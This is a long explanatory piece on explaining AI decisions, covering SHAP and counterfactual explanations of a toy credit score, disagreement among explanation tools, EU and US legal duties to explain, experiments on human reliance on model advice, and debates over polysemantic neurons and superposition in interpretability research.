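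The search has two cases. If she has lived at her address for less than two years, each missed payment lowers her score by 10 points, so she needs at least 1,000 euros of income per missed payment. The smallest change that meets this condition is one fewer missed payment and 200 euros more income. If she has lived there for two years, each missed payment lowers her score by only 5 points, and her score is 40 + 18 − 15 = 43 without any other change.

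| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One more year at her address | 43 | 0.2 |
| One missed payment fewer and 200 euros more income | 40 | 1.33 |
| Two missed payments fewer | 48 | 2 |
| 1,200 euros more income | 40 | 2 |

The explanation is therefore "You would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two years". This explanation cites the move, whereas with the typical customer as reference, SHAP attributed the result mainly to the missed payments.

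Both explanations are correct. SHAP divides up the difference between her score and another customer's, and the counterfactual gives a change that would have been enough to reverse the decision. A longer residence at her address would raise her score by 15 points, because it would halve the points deducted for all three missed payments. SHAP splits this joint effect equally, attributing 7.5 points to her time at the address and 7.5 to the payments. She could easily conclude from these figures that a longer residence would raise her score only to 35.5, which is still a refusal.

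### Practitioners with conflicting explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied what people do when such tools disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the tools disagreed. Most interviewees said two tools disagreed if they listed different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy listed by one tool as a reason to refuse a loan and by another as a reason to approve it.

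The researchers then compared six tools, including SHAP and LIME, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The tools generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The tools agreed more on photographs divided into large regions, where SHAP and LIME rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

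One of the measures makes the tools look more consistent than they were. It counts how many of the top five features two tools share, but there are only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. Two lists drawn at random would share 71 per cent of their entries on average.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners each looked at five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations of predictions about defendants. They saw some disagreement in 96 per cent of cases and then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared, and a method that multiplies each gradient by the input in 7 per cent. Many of their reasons had little to do with the particular case. A third concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and about another third were that an explanation matched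 the participant's intuition.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups as 86 per cent of responses, which represents 12 people. They picked the explanations to show various levels of agreement, so the study doesn't show how often tools conflict in ordinary use. It does suggest that experienced users often lack a good way to choose between conflicting explanations.

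Explanations can conflict even when no tool has failed. A tool that reports gradients would give the invented applicant's time at address a score of zero, because a few more days there would not change her credit score. That zero is also correct, as a measure of the effect of tiny changes. The problem arises when a company shows her one of these lists as "the reasons" without saying what it measures.

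*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree about them more often, and letting developers control how much disagreement remains. This might spare developers some confusion, but the tools can agree and still not answer the applicant's question.

### What SHAP cannot tell about changed inputs

Suppose the scoring company changes one number in its model, so that missed payments count double until someone has lived at their address for five years instead of two. The applicant has been there for one year and the typical customer for eight, so all eight scores in the SHAP calculation stay the same, and so do the contributions of −22.5, −7.5 and −6. But under the changed model, another year at her address would leave her score at 28, and she would still not get the contract. She can't tell from the SHAP figures which of the two models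 scored her.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a general version of this. The theorems cover any method that divides a prediction among the inputs and is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference group. It is linear if each input's contribution in the sum of two models equals the sum of its contributions in the two models separately. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, one of the heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

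Someone who sees only the contributions might use them to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher input would raise the score. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when that is right, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when that is right. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in the worst case the two add up to no more than 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

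For a model with a single input, completeness fixes that input's contribution at f(x) minus the average of f over the reference group. The model's output can rise, fall or stay flat near x without changing the contribution, as long as its values elsewhere keep the average the same. A larger reference group doesn't help, because the contribution still depends only on f(x) and the average.

The theorems hold under two conditions. The model must come from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks easily are. The question must also concern inputs close to the applicant's, while the reference group includes people further away. If the applicant knew that the model was linear, she could work out the effect of changing a feature from that feature's contribution. Her income is 600 euros below the reference and contributes −6 points,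 so each additional 100 euros would add one point.

The theorems cover the worst case and don't show how often SHAP will point in the right direction on real models, though it may do so often. They do mean that nobody can rely on it for this purpose without knowing more about the model. The same limit applies to recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision.

The paper recommends deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. One extra run, with two years at her address instead of one, answers the applicant's question under either version of the model. A counterfactual search does this systematically, which makes it the better tool for recourse, but it requires access to the model, which the scoring company has and the applicant usually doesn't.

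### What the law accepts as sufficient

Under the GDPR, the Court of Justice of the European Union judges an explanation of an automated decision mainly by whether it is intelligible and linked to the procedure actually used. The duty to explain covers hand-written formulas as well as learned models, but only when the decision is solely automated. In a 2023 case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the duty simply by leaving the final step to another company's employee.

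The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the existing text continues to apply.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision. The current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person finalises, if they are based on the system's output and significantly affect someone. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It might not cover CK's case at all, because a formula that people wrote by hand may not count as an AI system.

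It is harder to establish when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which, the law firm COBALT notes, include assessing people's creditworthiness.

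The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit-scoring system in use today predates those rules. Article 86 is formally in force, but a private lender seems to have no duty to explain its decisions under it before December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards if it keeps its old system. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

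The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would bring Article 86 close to the GDPR standard. The article's wording is less demanding, since a lender could comply by describing the main elements of a decision without saying what would have changed it.

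American law is narrower and easier to apply. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just state that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be factors it actually used, and according to the official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to be helpful. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. If the lender based the refusal on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

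Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender may choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. SHAP produced different explanations for the invented applicant depending on whether she was compared with a typical customer or one who just passed, so a lender might lawfully emphasise either her missed payments or her recent move.

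| Law | What the invented applicant could be told | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Which data the company used, that missed payments count double after a recent move, and that two years at her address would have changed the result | The bare formula, or "equal weighting" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | That an AI system's score led to the refusal, and that missed payments and her recent move were the main elements | A statement that a computer was involved |
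| US adverse-action notice | "Missed payments; length of residence" | "You did not reach the required score" |

### Contesting a decision and describing the model

An explanation can be true and still leave out what a person needs to contest a decision. Suppose two of the invented applicant's three missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. With the right data, she would have scored 48 and got the contract. If the company tells her only that another year at her address would have been enough, she has no reason to check her payment record. She would have found the error from the SHAP figures, although they would have misled her about the effect of staying another year.

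The company also chooses which true statement to make. If its model took points away from women, the company could still truthfully tell a woman that a higher income would have got her the contract. She would learn how to succeed next time but not that she had grounds for a complaint. A full description of the model would expose the discrimination, but she could not understand it if the model had hundreds of interacting inputs.

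The toy model presents no conflict, because its complete rule fits into two sentences and she can see from them what to check and what to change. For a model that nobody can summarise accurately, it would be better to give the applicant and an authority different information. The applicant would see the data used about her, receive a short explanation, and be able to ask what the model would have decided if details she chose were different. The authority would get the full model and test whether the explanation was faithful to it.

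The judgment in CK's case requires a company to show an authority or court whatever it withholds as a trade secret, but it doesn't require anyone to check an explanation when the company claims no secret. Such a check matters because "equal weighting" was too vague for CK to contest and apparently didn't match the assessment that had lost her the contract.

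## An experiment on predicting apartment prices with a model's help

CK wanted an explanation so that she could contest a decision. Doctors, judges and loan officers often need one earlier, when they must decide whether to follow a model's advice. Many researchers have assumed that people are better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when they can see how the model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments.

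### One model presented in four ways

The apartments were on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Participants, whom the researchers recruited online, saw eight facts about each one, such as its floor area, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. The simpler of two models used only two of these facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment randomly split 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups saw a model that used two of the apartments' eight features, one group with the model's weights shown and the other with the model as a black box. Two more groups saw a model that used all eight features, in the same two ways. The fifth group had no model. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, matched for all but one of the test apartments, so for those apartments the four groups with a model received the same advice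 and only its presentation differed.

After ten practice apartments, everyone priced twelve new ones. People with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction m, and then gave their own estimate u of the sale price. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They measured how far the first guess was from m. They also measured how far u was from m, separately for ten ordinary apartments and for two odd ones that the model overpriced.

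The researchers invented one of the odd apartments, which had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. A buyer would see that the extra bathrooms leave little room to live in, but the model adds $350,000 for each of them.

### The effects of visible workings

The version published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

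| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

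As expected, people who saw the simple formula were best at guessing its output. Their average error was still surprisingly large, given that anyone who did the sum would have been within $50,000. The formula is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but many participants evidently didn't do the calculation. People who saw all eight weights guessed worse than those who saw none.

The researchers also expected people to follow the simple, visible model more closely than the complex, hidden one, but they found no clear difference. This was despite people who saw the simple formula rating their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The model's average error was roughly $170,000. People who had a model predicted prices much more accurately than those who had none, but less accurately than if they had copied its answer.

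Most surprisingly, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. Here the groups did not clearly differ in how far their estimates were from the model's. For both apartments, people with any version of the model gave higher estimates than people without one.

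A second experiment produced much the same results with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth so that they resembled those in the rest of the country.

### Why people missed the mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw a model, and then revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the revised one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average weight did not clearly differ between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one. This time, seeing the model's workings also made no clear difference to how well people corrected its mistakes.

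Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. People who had already priced the apartment had already looked at it properly. To test this idea, they showed 800 more people the two-feature model and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These were the average estimates for the apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million:

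| | Workings visible | Workings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Seeing the model's workings made its mistake harder to catch in three of the four experiments, and a one-line warning removed the effect. Distraction is a plausible cause, but the warning's success doesn't prove it, because a warning would help anyone who had overlooked the bathrooms, whatever the reason. The formula may also have persuaded people, since "$350,000 per bathroom" looks like a reason for a high price.

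The visible formula was very useful to the researchers, who could see from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartment around that flaw. Like the doctors who found the asthma rule, they had time to examine the model as a whole, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Testing whether people can predict a model

Asking people to guess the model's output tests simulatability, which is how well people can predict what a model will do with a new input. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reports the objection that user studies favour simple explanations that match what people expect over ones that reflect the model. This is a good objection to studies that ask people to rate how clear an explanation feels, but it has less force against simulatability tests, which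 check people's guesses against the model's actual output.

People can still pass such a test without understanding the model. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of simulation tests for language models, points out that if a model is usually right, an "explanation" that only helps readers find the right answer will also help them predict the model's answer, even if it contains no information about how the model works.

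To prevent this, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made sure that the model was wrong on half of the test items, so knowing the right answer didn't help. Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another judged from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

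In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

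Hase and Bansal compared LIME with three other tools and a combination of all four. Anchor states a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. The prototype method uses a model that classifies an input by its similarity to known cases, and shows the closest case. The decision-boundary method lists small edits that lead step by step to a different output. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to students' accuracy. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

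| Tool | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant. Even those could be due to chance, because if no tool worked, about one comparison in a set of twenty would still pass the usual threshold. The study could also easily have missed real benefits, because the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points.

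In one case where LIME's explanation failed, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's rating became negative. LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so its explanation gave no reason to expect that replacing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were right.

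Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Predicting a model is useful to someone who has to make a decision only if it leads to a better decision. Many studies had found that people decide better with explanations, but in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that when the AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will look helpful. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI's help 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87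 per cent.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their studies, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer to the logic question.

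On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, so they and the AI corrected some of each other's mistakes. Those who also saw the AI's explanations reached 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either, even when a human expert had written them.

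For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. People agreed with the AI more often in both cases, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes.

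*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were in decisions, while tasks such as writing went better. Combining the two helped when people were more accurate than the AI and hurt when they were less accurate. Showing people explanations made no clear difference, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so a person's involvement probably lowers accuracy in more decisions now.

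Explanations written by language models can have the same effect as those in Bansal's study. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model added supporting details to its answer, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These explanations gave reasons for an answer but did not describe how the model had reached it. Informative explanations helped in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, but the calculator in that experiment was always right, so people had no bad advice to reject.

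### Why explanations need prior knowledge

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal reason why results like these are so mixed. Let f(x) be the right answer for an input x and g(x) the model's answer, and let z(x) be 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. A person can try to learn about f (the task), g (the model) or z (the model's errors). LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches all compute their explanations from g alone.

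Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about such explanations. If people can't see the model's answer, E can help them guess it, because E and the answer both depend on g. But once they have seen the answer, E can't give them any more information about f(x) or z(x) unless we assume they already know something about the task.

They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. A tool highlights "basketball" in an article that the model has labelled "sport". The alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with that label, but not whether the connection is correct. That depends on f, and the tool never consulted f. In symbols,

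P(f(x) | x, g, E) = P(f(x) | x, g)

which means that anyone who already has the input and the model learns nothing more about the right answer from the explanation. The alien doesn't have the whole model, only its answer, so the proof needs another assumption: that g(x) is the best answer anyone could get out of g. The alien therefore can't do better than copy it. A human reader can, because she knows what basketball is and would be suspicious if the tool had highlighted "Tuesday".

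Similarly, the heatmaps of the horse classifier were useful because the researchers already knew that a copyright tag isn't part of a horse.

The theorem follows quickly from its assumptions, but those assumptions leave out some useful cases. If a tool reports that the model is only 51 per cent sure, and such figures are reliable, even the alien learns that an error is likely. It still has no better answer, but it could ask someone else. Chen and colleagues also suggest adding information about f, such as how often the model has been right when it relied on a particular word. They accept that explanations can teach people about a task over time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single case.

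Prior knowledge is also not enough by itself. Most people who priced the small apartment with three bathrooms presumably knew that nobody needs that many in a small home. Seeing the formula should have prompted them to use that knowledge, but people who saw it corrected the price less than those who didn't.

Chen and colleagues gave 242 people a person's age and education and asked them to guess, with the help of an invented model, whether that person earned more than $50,000. For some participants, they renamed the two features "A" and "B" so that nobody could use prior knowledge. These participants agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real names.

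The other comparisons covered 70 people who believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more. When the model predicted what they would expect, they agreed 91 per cent of the time if the explanation cited education and 84 per cent if it cited age. When it predicted the opposite, they agreed less than 26 per cent of the time whichever feature the explanation cited. So people mostly compared the prediction with their own opinion, and the explanation made a small difference. As Chen and colleagues say, this doesn't test the theorems directly. It also can't show whether people decided well, because the model's answers were made up.

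### Weak incentives, lay participants and poor interfaces

Defenders of explanation tools can reply that these experiments were unfair tests. The people who priced apartments received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so they had little reason to do even simple arithmetic. Bansal and colleagues paid participants for each correct answer, with a bonus for accuracy above 90 per cent on reviews, which nobody could earn by copying an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Explanations still didn't help. This answers only part of the objection, because a one-dollar bonus is a much weaker motive than a doctor's responsibility for a patient.

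Most participants were also lay people, who may lack the knowledge they need according to Chen and colleagues' theorem. Experts have done little better so far. Kaur and colleagues, cited in the 2021 version of the apartment paper, found that data scientists trusted SHAP and additive models too much and misused them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when heatmaps accompanied the advice. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The heatmaps often highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but this did not protect the clinicians from the bad advice.

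The evidence best supports the complaint about poor interfaces. In the apartment experiments, showing people the model's workings did no clear harm when they made their own estimate first or saw a warning. But changing the display doesn't always help. Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's doubtful answers less often, but they weren't clearly more accurate overall.

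The warning also worked because the researchers knew which apartments would mislead the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual inputs. Such a model could flag a small flat with three bathrooms, but probably not a pneumonia patient with asthma, because asthma is common.

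## A neuron that responds to both cats and cars

The units inside a neural network come without names, unlike the bathrooms and square feet in the formula shown to the people who priced apartments. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these units do and how they combine to produce an answer. In a famous early example, one unit responded to both cats and cars, and much of the field concluded that single units were the wrong thing to study. In October 2026, one of the researchers behind that work argued that they had misread it.

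### The neuron in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a 2014 image network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied its individual units, or neurons. Many neurons detected things people have words for, such as curves or dogs' heads. The connections between neurons often made sense too. For example, a car detector drew on detectors for wheels and windows.

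Researchers can find out what a neuron responds to by collecting the photographs that activate it most. They can also start from random noise and adjust the pixels in small steps that raise the neuron's activation. This works like training, except that it changes the picture instead of the weights. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the resulting pictures showed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

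A neuron that responds to several things that seem unrelated to people is called polysemantic. People don't treat cats and cars as a single category, and AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual reading, that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". Anthropic (2023) cited the example first when arguing that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and popular accounts such as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeated it.

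Polysemantic neurons also cause practical problems. Switching off this neuron to stop the network from recognising cats may impair its recognition of cars. The neuron's activity alone doesn't show whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

### Three features in two neurons

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one proposed explanation for it. According to this explanation, a network needs more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature with a combination of neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 using very small networks.

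Suppose a network has two neurons and has to keep track of three features. In this invented example, the activations can be negative:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Boat | −1 | 0 |

If we plot neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis, the three features are arrows that point 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because its activation is 0.5 for a cat and 0.5 for a car.

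The next layer can still tell them apart. To read a feature, it multiplies each neuron's activation by that feature's number in the table, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. For a picture of a cat, the sum for "cat" is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. For "car" it is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87, or about −0.5, and for "boat" it is also −0.5. Both negative sums become zero, so the next layer reads only "cat".

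When several features occur together, their activations add up and the reading gets worse:

| In the picture | Neurons 1 and 2 | "Cat" | "Car" | "Boat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5, 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat, car and boat | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of superposition depends on how often features coincide. If cats, cars and boats each appear in 5 per cent of pictures, independently of one another, two or more appear together in about 7 pictures in 1,000, and superposition fails in those. A network that reserved one neuron for cats and the other for cars would fail to detect the boat in 50 pictures in 1,000. If each feature appeared in half of all pictures, both arrangements would fail half the time. Superposition therefore makes sense for rare features, and most things in the world are rare. A network with thousands of neurons also has room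 for a very large number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

The example also shows why superposition would make neurons hard to read. Turning all three arrows by the same angle changes what each neuron responds to, but the features are stored just as well. After a 60-degree clockwise turn, neuron 1 would have a positive activation only for cats. If networks store features this way, then which features share a neuron is largely accidental.

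### A second network to separate the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its input x is the list of activations in one layer of the original network. It calculates a larger set of features, each of which has a strength fᵢ that is zero or positive:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the constants bᵢ and the directions dᵢ to minimise

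‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. The directions must have a fixed length, or the program could shrink the second term by using long directions and small strengths.

In the example with two neurons, the penalty makes the answer unique. The three directions add up to zero, so a cat with strength 1 gives the same activations as a cat with strength 1 + t plus a car and a boat with strength t each. The penalty for the combination is λ(1 + 3t), which is lowest when t = 0, so the autoencoder uses only the cat direction. The penalty also makes the cat's strength slightly too low. If λ is 0.1, the best strength is 0.95, while the true value is 1.

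A larger autoencoder might learn different features. If cats and cars often appear together, a fourth feature with the direction (1, 0) could represent both at about half the penalty of using their separate features. The researcher chooses the number of features, so "cat with car" may be one feature in one autoencoder and two in another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that these features are more interpretable than neurons but are not the only way to divide up a model's activity.

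Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model in its 2023 paper, and the method soon became standard. It had other drawbacks besides the lack of a unique answer. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists the advantages researchers give up when they stop reading neurons directly: they don't have to train anything in between, they can remove a neuron to see what it did, and they can repeat the same reading on another version of the model. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, has pointed out that sparse autoencoders look only for straight lines, while networks often represent concepts as curved shapes.

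### Cammarata's reversal

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that people can study the model's neurons directly. He calls this a working hypothesis.

He now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron detects one feature that people can name, although few would have thought of it. A person and a network would also share a concept, which Fazi's claim of incommensurability makes unlikely. But someone who looks hard enough can find something that almost any two objects share, and cat legs, which also activated the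 neuron, fit the explanation less obviously. A good test would be to show the network V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars with the V removed.

*Zoom In* also described a car detector whose output seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second example.

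Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, of a kind that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In that version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He concludes that flaws in the old design, made worse by weak tools for looking at neurons, had produced the confusing mixtures.

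Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smallest should instead have contained the most arbitrary mixtures.

The two theories differ here, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that lack of room forces unrelated things together. It is weaker evidence about other networks, because the last layer of an image classifier feeds directly into 1,000 classes that people named, which makes it more likely than most layers to use human categories. A clean network with an improved design also doesn't prove that the original wasn't using superposition. Cammarata answers that he also retrained the original design, followed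 its least legible neurons as they developed, and found that they had grown into neighbouring concepts.

He calls this growth recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, but the finished neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who hasn't seen the steps. But a chain of small steps can connect very different things, so the theory needs a limit on how different the things a neuron detects can be before they count as unrelated.

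*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that the best possible code gives each neuron a single concept if activations cannot be negative, large activations are penalized, and some other assumptions hold. In the example with two neurons, the arrows could turn freely only because negative activations were allowed. But training doesn't necessarily find the best code, and neurons in many language models can have negative activations.

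### What neurons do in language models

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles because they can mean different things. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

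These figures are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and thresholds have changed since, so we can't tell from these figures how much more interpretable networks have become. Cammarata says the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the text before each activation.

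*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) followed on 10 November with measurements. Its five authors, including Cammarata, are all from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts. A small component called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few experts.

The researchers kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 per cent. So most of a neuron's effect comes from the few occasions when it is strongly active.

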